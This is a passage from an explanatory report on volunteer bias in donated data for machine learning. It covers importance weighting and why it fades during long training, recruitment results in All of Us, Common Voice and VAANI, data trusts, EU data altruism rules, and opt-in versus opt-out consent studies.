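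A donor with a weight of 100 affects training as much as four donors with a weight of 25 each, and any mistake in that donor's record is magnified to the same degree. Weights that depend on many characteristics tend to vary more, which makes training less stable. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to train a model to compress the inputs into a few useful features, and then calculate the weights from those features. On six datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four versions tested. Its guarantees depend on the compressed features keeping everything relevant to the prediction.

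Weighting can also lose its effect as a large neural network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that number. Networks trained with different weights then gave individual pictures the same label about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

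Weights matter when a model can't fit everyone and has to accept a larger error for one person to get a smaller one for another. In a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly, there is no such trade-off. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Intuitively, for a simple classifier, giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Long training moves the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, and copying an example doesn't change that example's position, so the boundary ends up in the same place.

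Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weighting loses its effect during long training because of the shape of the usual loss, cross-entropy, and not because of the size of the network. Once the network classifies an example correctly, this loss shrinks exponentially with the margin, which measures how far the example lies on the right side of the boundary. Quadrupling the example's weight is then equivalent to reducing its margin by about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4. Long training keeps increasing the margins until a difference of 1.4 hardly matters. If the loss instead shrinks as one divided by the margin, quadrupling the weight is equivalent to cutting the margin to a quarter, which matters however large the margins become.

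Test accuracy with losses of this second kind was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. But in one case that Wang and colleagues analysed mathematically, cubing the ordinary weights gave the best results, which would turn a ratio of 4 to 1 into 64 to 1. A developer who uses one of these losses therefore still has to check whether the weights are the right size.

Byrd and Lipton found simpler remedies. Stopping training early preserved the effect of the weights, and penalising large coefficients (L2 regularisation) restored some of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Removing some of the pictures of one animal from the training data clearly changed the network's predictions, so Byrd and Lipton suggest that discarding examples could replace weighting when the dataset is large enough. In the home-care example, the council could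 keep all 2,000 donors who need care and a random quarter of the others. This would discard 24,000 records and leave 10,000 donors, with the correct 20% in need.

The fading of weights may be less of a problem for developers who adjust an existing language model. When Byrd and Lipton trained one such model, BERT, to recognise paraphrases, the results for the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. The evidence for fading also comes mostly from weights based on the answer the model must predict, such as cat or dog, whereas volunteer data often need weights based on inputs such as age. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a study about the size of a student project, also found that weights had an effect early in training on pictures, but its test with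 skewed inputs was inconclusive.

Weights keep their effect when a developer uses them only for testing, because calculating a weighted average of errors involves no training. A developer can keep some donors' data out of training, weight it to resemble the target population and measure how often the model is wrong on it. This gives a fair estimate of the model's error in that population if the weights account for every relevant difference between it and the donors.

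### A limit on error when the weights are incomplete

The upper limit on a medical model's error that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 extends this weighted test to cases where full population data exist for only some of the characteristics that affect joining. It multiplies each donor's loss by two factors:

upper limit = average over donors of (w × φ × ℓ)

The first factor, w, is an ordinary weight for characteristics with full data, such as income. The second, φ, allows for the worst case on characteristics without full data, such as disability. Suppose a combination of inputs and outcome occurs in 5% of better-off donors but in 15% of better-off donors who are disabled. Then φ is 3 for better-off donors with that combination, which triples the weight of the model's errors on them. The method chooses the worst case separately for each combination, so the limit can be higher than the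 error in any possible population.

To work out which other characteristics affect joining, the method searches for weights that match the donors' averages to the population's, then keeps the characteristics on which those weights clearly depend. It relies on the earlier assumption that similar joiners and non-joiners have the same mix of inputs and outcomes. It also requires every kind of person in the population to have some chance of being in the data. If housebound people cannot join, for example, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

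Liu and colleagues tested the method by treating 255,612 All of Us participants as a population and drawing skewed samples from it. The true error was within the limit in 97% of the tests. The best alternative, ordinary weighting with the available characteristics, gave an error estimate at least as large as the true error in 82%. This comparison favours the new method, because an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, while a limit is meant to be high. The researchers also chose which recorded characteristics would affect selection, so the tests can't show how often the assumptions hold for real volunteers.

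A more realistic test used patients from one Boston hospital as the skewed data and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the limit came close to the model's actual error in All of Us. The weighting studies show that All of Us isn't nationally representative, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. The test therefore doesn't establish what the error would be among Americans in general.

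When samples were small or selection was very strong, the limit sometimes fell below the true error. The weights can also vary greatly, which reduces precision. In the All of Us tests, the effective sample size was about one twenty-sixth of the number of donors. Liu and colleagues provide checks for these problems, and advise developers who find a high limit to delay using the model and consider collecting more representative data.

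## Targeted recruitment: what it fixes and what it leaves

Weighting can't help a group with no donors, and it gives unstable results for a group with only a few. Targeted recruitment brings more people from these groups into the data. The best way to recruit them depends on where in the process a project is losing them.

| Method | Where it prevents losses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
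| Quotas, which set how many donors to accept from each group | Selection among volunteers | Recruiters fill the quota with the easiest people to reach |
| Oversampling, which invites a group at a higher rate than others | Invitation | The people who accept may be unusual for their group |
| Outreach through trusted local bodies, such as clinics | Hearing about the project and agreeing to join | People with no contact with those bodies stay missing |
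| Payment | Agreeing and finishing | Much of the money goes to people who would have donated anyway |
| Technical help | Obtaining and uploading the data | Arranging the help can become another obstacle |

A quota can fail in the same way as weighting. In one version of the home-care example, 1% of residents who need care donate and 4% of the others do, whatever their age. People aged 80 and over are 20% of residents but only 5,000 of the 34,000 donors, or 15%. If the council recruits more of them in the same way until it has 7,250, they make up 20% of donors. The share of donors who need care then rises from 5.9% to 6.8%, the same figure that weighting by age gave, while the true share among residents is 20%. The extra donors make estimates for older people more precise, but they are just as unusually healthy as the first 5,000.

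Outreach can do better because it can reach people in need even when no census records who they are. Suppose half of the 200,000 residents who need care already receive some, and their care workers help them donate, which raises their participation probability from 1% to 7%. The council then has 7,000 donors who receive care, 1,000 who need it but get none, and 32,000 who don't need it. The share of donors who need care is 20%, the same as in the population. But 88% of the donors who need care already receive some, compared with half of all residents in need. A model used to find people resembling these donors would mostly find people like the council's existing clients.

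### Why the sampling rates matter

Oversampling deliberately makes a dataset unrepresentative to learn more about a small group. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents in a minority group, 30% of whom need care, and 900,000 other residents, 10% of whom do. The overall rate is 12%. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 people from the minority, giving a margin of error of nine percentage points for that group. Drawing 500 people at random from each group cuts the margin to four points.

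In this sample, however, 20% of people need care. To recover the true rate, the city has to know that it drew one in 200 minority residents and one in 1,800 of the others. Weighting their responses by 200 and 1,800 gives a rate of 12%. Sampling more of the minority teaches the city more about them but makes the citywide estimate less precise, reducing its effective sample size from 1,000 to about 610.

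Kambara and colleagues used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) as their reference sample. Between 2017 and March 2020, NHANES oversampled Black, Hispanic, Asian and low-income Americans, among others, and published weights to correct for it. It stopped oversampling by race and income in its 2021–2023 round. Anyone who ignored the weights could mistake that change in design for a change in the American population.

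Weighting by known sampling rates corrects only for whom the organisers invited. If half of the healthy minority residents in the example accept the invitation but only a quarter of those who need care do, about 18% of the minority sample will need care instead of 30%. The weight of 200 then carries that error into the estimate for the whole city.

### Whom All of Us recruited

All of Us doesn't draw its participants at random, so it has no sampling rates. *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* lists three ways to join: the programme's website, invitations from hospitals and community health centres, and outreach events. According to *Additive and Multiplicative Effects of Socially Stigmatized Identities Using Linear Regression*, the programme recruited at more than 340 sites and online, focusing on people who lacked access to the health systems that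 usually lead research.

*Subtyping Social Determinants of Health in the "All of Us" Program* reports that the programme aims for at least a million participants, 75% of them from populations under-represented in research. The definition of under-represented covers sex, sexual orientation and disability as well as race and ethnicity. A project could therefore meet the overall target and still have too few people from a particular group.

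*Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease Among All of Us* (Yang, Admassu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 413,457 adults who had joined the programme by mid-2022 with participants in NHANES. The table also shows the participants who completed a survey about their own and their family's health, and those whose medical records the programme had linked.

| | US adults | All participants | Completed health survey | Linked medical records |
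|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.5% | 18.6% | 9.1% | 19.9% |
| Hispanic | 16.3% | 15.6% | 9.3% | 16.6% |
| Asian | 6.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 20.4% | 35.5% | 41.1% | 38.0% |
| Less than 12 years of schooling | 10.7% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| No health insurance | 13.3% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |

Recruitment worked for Black Americans. All of Us had enrolled about 77,000 of them, while UK Biobank, a larger dataset at the time, has about 8,000 Black participants. The US and UK have different populations, but All of Us gives a model far more Black participants to learn from. Recruitment worked less well for Asian Americans and people without insurance, whose shares were about half of what they should have been.

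Much of the gain disappeared at the health survey. Only 22% of Black participants completed it, compared with 58% of white participants. So did 16% of people with less than 12 years of schooling, compared with 54% of those with more than 12. As a result, Black Americans were over-represented among participants but under-represented among those who completed the survey. The programme had tested its questions with varied groups and aimed for the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old, so difficult wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

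Linking medical records did not cause the same loss. The programme had records for 74% of Black participants and 68% of white participants. Linkage requires permission and a cooperating health provider, but participants don't have to fill in another form. A project that wants to keep the people it worked hard to recruit may therefore do better to ask less of them later than to recruit more people.

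The same loss can affect analyses that need complete answers. *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data* used data from 100,391 participants and found that non-Hispanic white adults were over-represented compared with a 2020 national survey. Before weighting, the two sources differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points across the characteristics examined.

### Why recruited members may not be typical of their group

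Yang and colleagues then compared self-reported rates of heart disease and related conditions in the two sources. Overall, All of Us participants had rates similar to those of American adults. But they were about ten years older on average, and within each age group they generally had less disease. A developer who checked only the overall rates would have missed this difference, because the participants' older age offset it.

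White participants had lower rates of disease than white Americans in general, while Black participants had higher rates of several conditions than Black Americans in general. For example, 19.2% of Black participants reported diabetes, compared with 12.5% of Black Americans, and 42.2% reported high blood pressure, compared with 39%. However, Black participants had a lower rate of chronic kidney disease.

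These comparisons don't adjust for age. Black participants were on average 11 years older than Black adults nationally, which probably explains part of their extra disease. But white participants were also 11 years older than white adults nationally and still had less disease, so age alone can't explain why the two groups differ from the population in opposite directions. Perhaps more of the Black participants joined through clinics, where people are more likely to be ill, while more of the white participants volunteered directly.

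Whatever the cause, the gap in diabetes rates between Black and white participants is larger than in the US population, so a model trained on these answers could exaggerate the national gap.

The choice of records also affects measured disease rates. Participants with linked medical records had higher rates than the national survey for every condition except stroke. Some of them really were sicker, but doctors' codes and people's own reports also capture different things. Yang and colleagues point out that two studies that found more disease in All of Us than in the country as a whole used medical codes. This may explain why Kambara and colleagues describe the programme as having no healthy volunteer bias, while Yang and colleagues found a modest one.

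Weighting brings most of the disease rates that Chen and colleagues examined closer to national benchmarks, but gaps remain. Kambara and colleagues say that matching the national population was never the programme's main goal. A dataset built to study neglected groups can serve that purpose and still need correction before anyone uses it to estimate how common a disease is.

On 30 June 2026, NIH, the American medical research agency behind All of Us, released data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 genomes and nearly 482,000 medical records (NIH, 2026). It called this the world's largest database to combine the two. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* that the programme's funding was being cut at the time. Less money could make the remaining gaps harder to close, since outreach through clinics and local events needs staff.

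### Attempts to help and persuade donors

In their two German studies of social media donation, Hase and Haim tested whether a project can help more people finish and so reduce losses like those at the All of Us health survey. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the request, so differences in results between the versions can't come from participants choosing their own.

The 345 students were split into three groups. One received only written instructions, another had to meet a helper, in person or online, to request their files, and the third had to meet one to upload them. The donation rates were 24%, 19% and 16%, respectively. Having to make time for a meeting may have put some people off, or the differences may be due to chance. Hase and Haim had planned for 504 students, and with only about 115 in each group, a gap of eight points isn't strong evidence that help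 reduces donation. The meetings were also compulsory, so the study doesn't show what happens when people can ask for help if they get stuck.

Another version offered participants a personal report on their social media use. Among students, 21% of those offered the report donated, compared with 19% of the others. In the online panel of 2,039 people, the rate was 12% in both groups. The report may not have been much of a reward, because it compared what people had already said about their media use with the German average and included nothing from the files.

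Hase and Haim also showed half of the panel a video explaining how donated data could help society with problems such as fake news. This made no difference either, as 12% of each group donated. The panel was large enough that an increase of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up, so the video and the report can't have had a large effect on people like those on the panel.

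None of the methods made the donors more typical. Hase and Haim measured the average gap between donors and everyone surveyed across traits such as age, politics and technical skill. In the panel, the gap was 7 points with the personal report and 6 without it. It was 6 points with or without the video. Among students, the gap was 7 points with written instructions, 8 with help requesting the files and 12 with help uploading them.

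These experiments didn't test the effect of payment, since everyone could enter a draw for a €10 voucher for completing the survey and a €50 voucher for donating. Hase and Haim cite two earlier studies with more encouraging results. Silber and colleagues found that payment increased participation in data donation, and Kmetty and colleagues found that it increased people's stated willingness to donate. The second result needs more caution because stated willingness is a weak guide to what people do, as the nine-month follow-up described earlier showed.

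Payment can also cost more per extra donor than the amount offered. Suppose 120 out of 1,000 people would donate for nothing, and offering €10 raises the number to 180. The project pays €1,800 for 60 extra donors, or €30 each. If the offer raises donation by half in every group, the donors will be no more representative than before. Payment reduces volunteer bias only if it raises donation proportionally more in underrepresented groups, so a trial needs to report who the extra donors were and how many there were.

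Researchers can also change when they ask for a data donation. In *Can't get enough data?*, Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment with more than 2,000 members of a German panel. Some would be invited to an ordinary survey and asked to donate at the end, while others would know about the donation from the start. The researchers expected the second approach to attract fewer people but persuade a larger share of them to donate. If so, some people would drop out at the invitation instead of at the donation request. That dropout would be harder to measure, because people who decline the invitation leave no survey answers to compare with the donors'.

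### Open volunteering for speech data

Speech recognition offers a second test of targeted recruitment, because some projects accept anyone and others set quotas. Mozilla's Common Voice is open to everyone, and volunteers check each other's recordings. Speakers can choose whether to state their age, sex and accent.

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses an English release with recordings from 98,579 people. The data had no male or female label for 39% of them. After removing speakers without usable labels for sex, age and accent, or with only one recording, the researchers had 11,209 left. Of these, 80% were men and 5% were in the oldest age group. Those two figures may not describe all the volunteers, because nearly nine in ten were removed and people who fill in their details may differ from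 those who don't.

The Pashto collection shows how much outreach can achieve. Pashto has more than 60 million speakers, mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but Common Voice had only nine of them in March 2024 and 971 by June. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and Rehman, 2026) attributes the increase to coverage that a local organiser had arranged, through journalists, on the Pashto service of Voice of America, an international broadcaster. The organisers had already translated the website and made instructional videos, so people who heard about the project could use it.

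Growth then slowed. The number of speakers reached 1,463 in June 2025 and rose by only 20 over the next three months. Most contributors came from the diaspora, and Rahman and Rehman think northern dialects are probably over-represented. In the September 2025 release, 98% of speakers gave no gender, so the labels don't show whether the broadcasts reached women as well as men. Without a record of who responds to its outreach, a project can't correct the balance in its next campaign.

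Three months later the collection had grown 19-fold, from 147 hours to 2,769. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, found that most of the growth came from people recording more, since the number of speakers rose only about 4.5-fold. They also reported a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for speakers' contributions, on a scale where 0 means everyone contributes equally and a value close to 1 means one person contributes nearly everything. The coefficient would be the same if about 400 of the 6,654 speakers had made all the approved recordings in equal numbers.

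People in their twenties and thirties made 79% of the recordings, and people aged 60 or over made less than 0.1%. The labels for sex are even harder to interpret. Of the recordings, 58% were labelled as women's, 0.3% as men's, and the rest had no stated sex. But when Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 unlabelled recordings, many of the voices sounded male. A few prolific women could also have made a large share of the labelled recordings, so the 58% is a poor guide to the share of speakers who were women.

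### What VAANI's quotas achieved

VAANI, an Indian project, set out to avoid these problems. It recruited 158,441 speakers in 165 districts through local coordinators, who travelled to different places within each district (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, *VAANI*, 2026). Companies hired for the work had to find at least 800 speakers per district, balance men and women, and spread ages evenly from 20 to 70. Speakers had to prove with identity documents that they were native to the area. They described pictures instead of reading sentences, so people who couldn't read could take part.

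No speaker could contribute more than 15 minutes. The collection contains 31,255 hours of speech, about 12 minutes per person, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate it as they do the Pashto recordings. With that cap and average, the Gini coefficient can't be much above 0.2.

The quota for sex also worked, since 52.8% of speakers were women. The age quota failed. An even spread would have put 20% of speakers in each ten-year band, but 61% were aged 20 to 30 and only 4% were 60 to 70. Software can easily stop a recording after 15 minutes, but balancing ages means turning away willing young people and searching for older ones, which the coordinators may have found too slow.

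Even if the age quota had worked, the speakers wouldn't have matched the population, because India has far more people in their twenties than in their sixties. An even spread across ages would give a model enough older voices to learn from, but a developer would need to weight the results by age to estimate the model's error for Indian adults as a whole.

Removing the need to read didn't bring many people with little schooling into VAANI. Graduates made up 34% of speakers and another 38% had finished twelfth grade, while fewer than 13% had left school before completing tenth grade. The dataset includes 105 languages, more than any earlier open Indian speech dataset, but nearly half of the hours are in Hindi and only about four minutes are in Paniya. VAANI had also reached only 165 of India's roughly 800 districts.

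### Whether a different mix of speakers reduces errors

Developers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. An average can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a system has a word error rate of 30% for people over 60 and 10% for everyone else. If older people provide 4% of the words in the test, the overall rate is 10.8%. If they provide 20%, the same system's overall rate is 14%.

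Rahman and Rehman fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper speech model on Pashto recordings from Common Voice and reached a word error rate of 13.4%. They tested it on different volunteers from the same collection, who were also reading sentences aloud. The result shows that the donated recordings are useful, but the test didn't measure how well the model works for people who rarely volunteer, such as older speakers, or in ordinary conversation.

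To test the effect of where speakers live, Pulikodan and colleagues trained a separate version of Whisper on Hindi from each of nine Indian states, then tested every version on speakers from all nine. The models tended to make fewer errors on speech from nearby states than from distant ones. A large Hindi collection from one region is therefore a poor substitute for recordings from the others.

The amount of training data ranged from 4.5 hours for Andhra Pradesh to 130 hours for Bihar, so a direct comparison of two models would mix the effect of region with the effect of quantity. Comparing one model's results across states avoids that problem, although recordings from some states may be harder to transcribe. The experiment also doesn't show how much VAANI's missed age quota affected errors. A test would keep the total hours fixed, raise the share of older speakers from 4% to 20%, and measure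 the change in errors separately for older and younger people.

Targeted recruitment won't fix every difference in error rates between groups. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 400 studies, describes higher error rates for speakers of African American English and people who stutter, among others. Missing voices in the training data are one cause. But telephone compression software also degrades women's voices more than men's, and some voice systems treat a long pause as the end of a sentence. A system that stops listening after two seconds of silence will cut off a person who needs three seconds to find a word, however many such speakers its developer recruited.

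## Data trusts, consent rules and other governance

Recruiters can invite people and help them donate, but whoever governs a dataset decides whether it includes people who never reply, who may use it, and for what. Some reformers want to give this control to data trusts or other bodies accountable to the people the data describe. Others want to change the consent rule so that people are included unless they object. The evidence that consent rules affect who is in the data is much stronger than the evidence that trusts do.

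### How a data trust works

Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, set out the best-known version of a data trust. Members pool their data rights by handing them to trustees, who exercise them on everyone's behalf, and the data themselves can stay where they are. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to see the data an organisation holds on them, move a copy elsewhere and, in some cases, have the data erased. Using these rights individually takes time and knowledge, and one person has little bargaining power against a large company.

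The trustees owe the members undivided loyalty. This is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which only requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted in the members' interests, and a court can enforce the trust. Trustees may receive a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to make technology companies the guardians of their users' data. A company that profits from the data would have a conflict of interest, like a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes.

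Each trust's founding terms define what its trustees may agree to. If the members want to support medical research but keep their records away from insurers, the trustees could offer hospitals access on that condition and try to withdraw the data from any hospital that broke it. They wouldn't always succeed, because the GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously damage a study. Other trusts could aim for the highest payment or the strongest privacy, and people could switch between them. Some trustees would consult their members constantly and others rarely.

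The proposal also faces a legal obstacle. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court for them, but it doesn't mention authorising anyone to request, move or erase their data. Delacroix and Lawrence think national governments could allow this without breaking EU law.

### Cooperatives and data altruism organisations

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, notes in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* that people use these terms loosely. Some "data trusts" are only standard contracts for sharing data between companies, with no trustees in the legal sense. The members of a data cooperative own it and usually vote on how it is run. A trust that consulted its members on everything would work much like a cooperative, but its trustees would also have the legal duty of loyalty.

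A recognised data altruism organisation is a non-profit, listed on a public register under the EU's Data Governance Act, that collects data for purposes such as health research, transport or official statistics. Its donors give data for the common good and may have no say in running it. According to *Chapter IV*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, donors may be compensated only for their costs. An organisation could refund a bus fare but couldn't pay people extra to attract those who rarely donate.

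Few organisations have joined the register. In May 2025 it had a single entry, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025), and the European Commission gave up writing the detailed rulebook that the law required. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), names DATALOG, a non-profit founded in Barcelona, as one of the pioneers on the register. With so few organisations, nobody can yet test whether official recognition attracts different donors.

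The EU may soon simplify its data altruism scheme as part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to its digital laws. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would repeal the Data Governance Act and move the altruism rules into the Data Act. It would replace the national registers with a single EU one, and drop the rulebook, the planned standard consent form and governments' duty to have a policy on data altruism. Recognised organisations would still have to be non-profit and independent of companies, tell donors what their data are for, and let them withdraw consent electronically. An organisation that persistently broke the rules would lose its label and its place on the register.

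None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, after which the two sides will negotiate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants lawmakers to reject the new chapters unless they restore or improve existing safeguards.

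Neither version of the scheme would do much about volunteer bias. The duties in the May draft cover purposes, consent, security and honest marketing. An organisation could meet all of them even if nearly all its donors were healthy graduates, and it wouldn't have to check for this skew or disclose it.

### Whether these bodies reduce the skew

Projects lose many willing donors when people have to transfer their own data, and a trust could help with this. In the German Facebook study, technical problems were the main reason willing people gave for not donating. Trustees with the right to request data could collect the files themselves, so members wouldn't have to download or upload anything.

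But people would first have to join a data trust. In the earlier example of two equally willing groups of 1,000 people, group A produced 216 donors and group B only 70, mainly because people in group B had more trouble obtaining and uploading their files. If trustees did that work for everyone who had heard of the project and agreed to donate, group A would have 360 donors and group B 280. But if only 60% of these people in group A and 30% in group B joined the trust, the numbers would fall to 216 and 84, and the trust would have replaced one source of skew with another nearly as large.

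Delacroix and Lawrence warn that trusts could strengthen only the least vulnerable people, those who already understand what happens to their data. One of their remedies is to assign everyone who makes no choice to a publicly funded default trust, as some countries enrol workers in a pension. They admit that this is paternalistic, and say that members would have to be able to leave very easily and that someone would have to keep checking whether the default terms suited them. The correction to the skew would come from the default, which a government could set without creating a trust.

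Letting people choose between data trusts could even make the data less representative. If people with a stigmatised illness prefer trusts that refuse all research, those who join one have no chance of being included, and weighting can't replace them. Trustees could also withdraw the data of thousands of similar people with a single decision.

The trustees of a data trust have no duty to people who did not join it. If a health trust had a surplus, it could spend the money on better services for members or on recruiting people unlike them. Recruitment would improve a model meant for the whole country, but the trustees could justify it only if the trust's terms allowed it or the members would benefit. This limit matters less when members make up most of the population the model is meant for. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of the Māori language from its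 own community and controls who may use them. A speech model built from these recordings is mainly for Māori speakers, so the people who control the data are largely the same people who need the model.

Defenders of community control argue that people who refuse to give data to a company or government may give it to a body they trust. Several findings make this plausible. Trust in researchers predicted donation in both the Facebook study and the Dutch study of older adults. Broadcast appeals helped Common Voice recruit hundreds of Pashto speakers, and community health centres helped All of Us enrol many Black Americans.

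None of these projects was a trust or a cooperative, though, so they are evidence for trusted messengers and not for a particular legal form. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets members decide which research projects may use their health data, but even a large membership wouldn't show that cooperatives attract different donors, since most members might have joined any health study. A good test would randomly assign similar people to be invited to donate through a cooperative or a university, then compare both groups of donors with a census. It would also have to count how many of the cooperative's donors were people the university had failed to attract.

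### What happens when inclusion is the default

Changing the default has been tested in this way only once. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (2023), de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of consent to the use of existing health records. Patients had to fill in at most a consent form, so the studies separate the effect of consent from most of the other steps at which donors drop out.

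In a randomised trial in South Australia, Berry and colleagues wrote to 1,129 mothers of new babies, asking to link each child's vaccination and hospital records and look for side effects. Half the mothers had to reply if they agreed, and the other half had to reply if they objected. The researchers could use 21% of the children's records under opt-in and 96% under opt-out.

Only 4.4% of the mothers in the opt-out group objected. Because the letters were assigned at random, about the same share of the opt-in group would presumably have objected if given the opt-out letter. Roughly three-quarters of the mothers would therefore have done nothing under either rule, which would have excluded them under opt-in and included them under opt-out.

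The opt-in rule also changed the mix of families. Mothers with a degree were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by year 10, at about 16. Those in the highest income band were twice as likely as those in the lowest, and those aged 40 or over were four times as likely as those under 25. The opt-out group showed no clear difference by age, education or income. The review reports slightly fewer males in that group, which must refer to the babies, but this was one of several comparisons and may be due to chance.

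With only 25 objectors, the trial could easily have missed real differences between them and everyone else. But so few people can't distort most results much, whoever they are. Suppose 20% of families have some need. If 4.4% of families are missing, the rate in the data will be 16.3% if all of the missing families have the need and 20.9% if none do. With 79% missing, as under opt-in, the rate in the data could be anything from 0% to 94%. A high inclusion rate therefore limits the error even if no one knows why people stayed out.

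This protection is weaker for rare needs. If 1% of people have a stigmatised condition and half of them object, the data will show a rate of about 0.5%. The error is half a percentage point, but a service planned from these data would have room for only half the patients.

A Minnesota study by Jacobsen and colleagues shows how much the number of usable records can depend on how consent rules treat people who don't reply. The researchers asked 2,463 patients to return a form allowing or refusing the use of their medical records. About 79% agreed, 3% refused and 18% didn't reply. State law at the time counted no reply as permission, so the researchers could use 97% of the records. If the law had counted no reply as refusal, they could have used only 79%.

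### How far opt-in can be improved

The average consent rate in the 13 studies that used only opt-in was 84%. This figure can make the rule look less harmful than it is, because three large studies account for more than four-fifths of the people in the average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%, and the median was 66%.

Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers asked. When they or hospital staff asked for a spoken answer, in person or by telephone, about 86% of people agreed, compared with 57% when they asked by post. De Man and colleagues give a rate of 75.5% for postal studies that sent reminders, but the numbers in their table work out at 61%, compared with 53% without reminders. In a British study of stroke patients by Jackson and colleagues, staff gave people a leaflet and then usually asked them face to face, and 99% agreed. A project that can't use opt-out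 can therefore include nearly as many people as one that does, at least in a hospital, if it has staff to ask patients. De Man and colleagues caution that a clinician who explains a study in person can also steer the patient's answer.

People also agreed more often to broad consent, which covers many future studies, than to consent for a single study (90% against 79%). However, researchers mostly sought broad consent in person or during registration, while nearly all the single-study requests with low agreement rates went by post, so the difference may have little to do with the breadth of the consent.

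The review concludes that people who opt in are more often male, better educated, richer and healthier. Some of these findings are firmer than others, because few studies compared each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Opt-in studies comparing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 2 | People who agreed were more educated in both |
| Ethnicity | 2 | Some minority groups agreed less often in both |
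| Health | 4 | People who didn't agree were sicker in two |
| Income | 2 | People who agreed were richer in one |
| Sex | 4 | Women agreed less often in one |
| Age | 6 | Older people agreed less often in two and more often in one |

A medical register can underrepresent the sickest patients even when most patients consent to join. Elwood and colleagues found that about 89% of patients had agreed to join a New Zealand breast cancer register. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of patients who had not agreed, compared with 3% of those who had. These figures imply that about 4% of all patients had cancer that had spread, so the register understated that share by about a quarter. A model trained on the register would learn too little about the patients with the greatest need.

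Some of these women had not refused. The register's data don't distinguish patients who declined from those who were never offered a form, and staff may have been reluctant to raise the subject with someone who had just received very bad news. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a trust could let people choose their terms before they fall ill. If it worked, this would keep more of the sickest patients in the data, which is probably the best argument for trusts as a remedy for skew. A health service could get the same benefit by asking everyone when they register with a doctor.

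The evidence for opt-out comes from only two groups, the Australian mothers and the Minnesota patients. Most of the opt-in studies covered patients with one condition, who may care more than others about research into it. The difference in the randomised trial was large enough to leave little doubt that the default matters, but the difference may be smaller or larger for other kinds of data.

### Objections from autonomy and trust

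The main objection to opt-out is that silence isn't agreement. Some of the Australian mothers who did nothing were probably content, while others may never have opened the letter, and the trial data don't show which were which. De Man and colleagues say that an opt-out leaves well-informed patients with considerable control, but few studies check whether patients are well informed.

Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear positive act, so researchers who include people by default need another legal basis, such as research in the public interest. Countries apply this differently. Under a Dutch code of conduct, researchers should normally ask for consent, but they can cite volunteer bias as a reason not to if asking would produce a low or selective response that they couldn't correct for. The research must still serve the public interest, and researchers must respect objections.

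People may also object in large numbers if they think an institution has acted without properly telling them. In 2016, NHS England closed care.data, a plan to collect GP records from everyone who didn't object, after years of criticism that it threatened privacy and was poorly explained to the public. An opt-out rule that loses public trust can leave researchers with less data than a well-run request for permission would.

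Trust is likely to be harder to win for commercial uses. The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus would let companies train AI on personal data without asking, if this is in their "legitimate interest", while people keep a right to object. Rudl calls this legal basis shaky. The proposal is in effect an opt-out rule, and would probably bring in many users who would never reply to a request. But in the Swiss experiment with a ballot chatbot, two-thirds of participants who set conditions on their donated conversations allowed only academic research. A company could make its data more complete by including people who would have said no, but the data would still leave out people who don't use its service.

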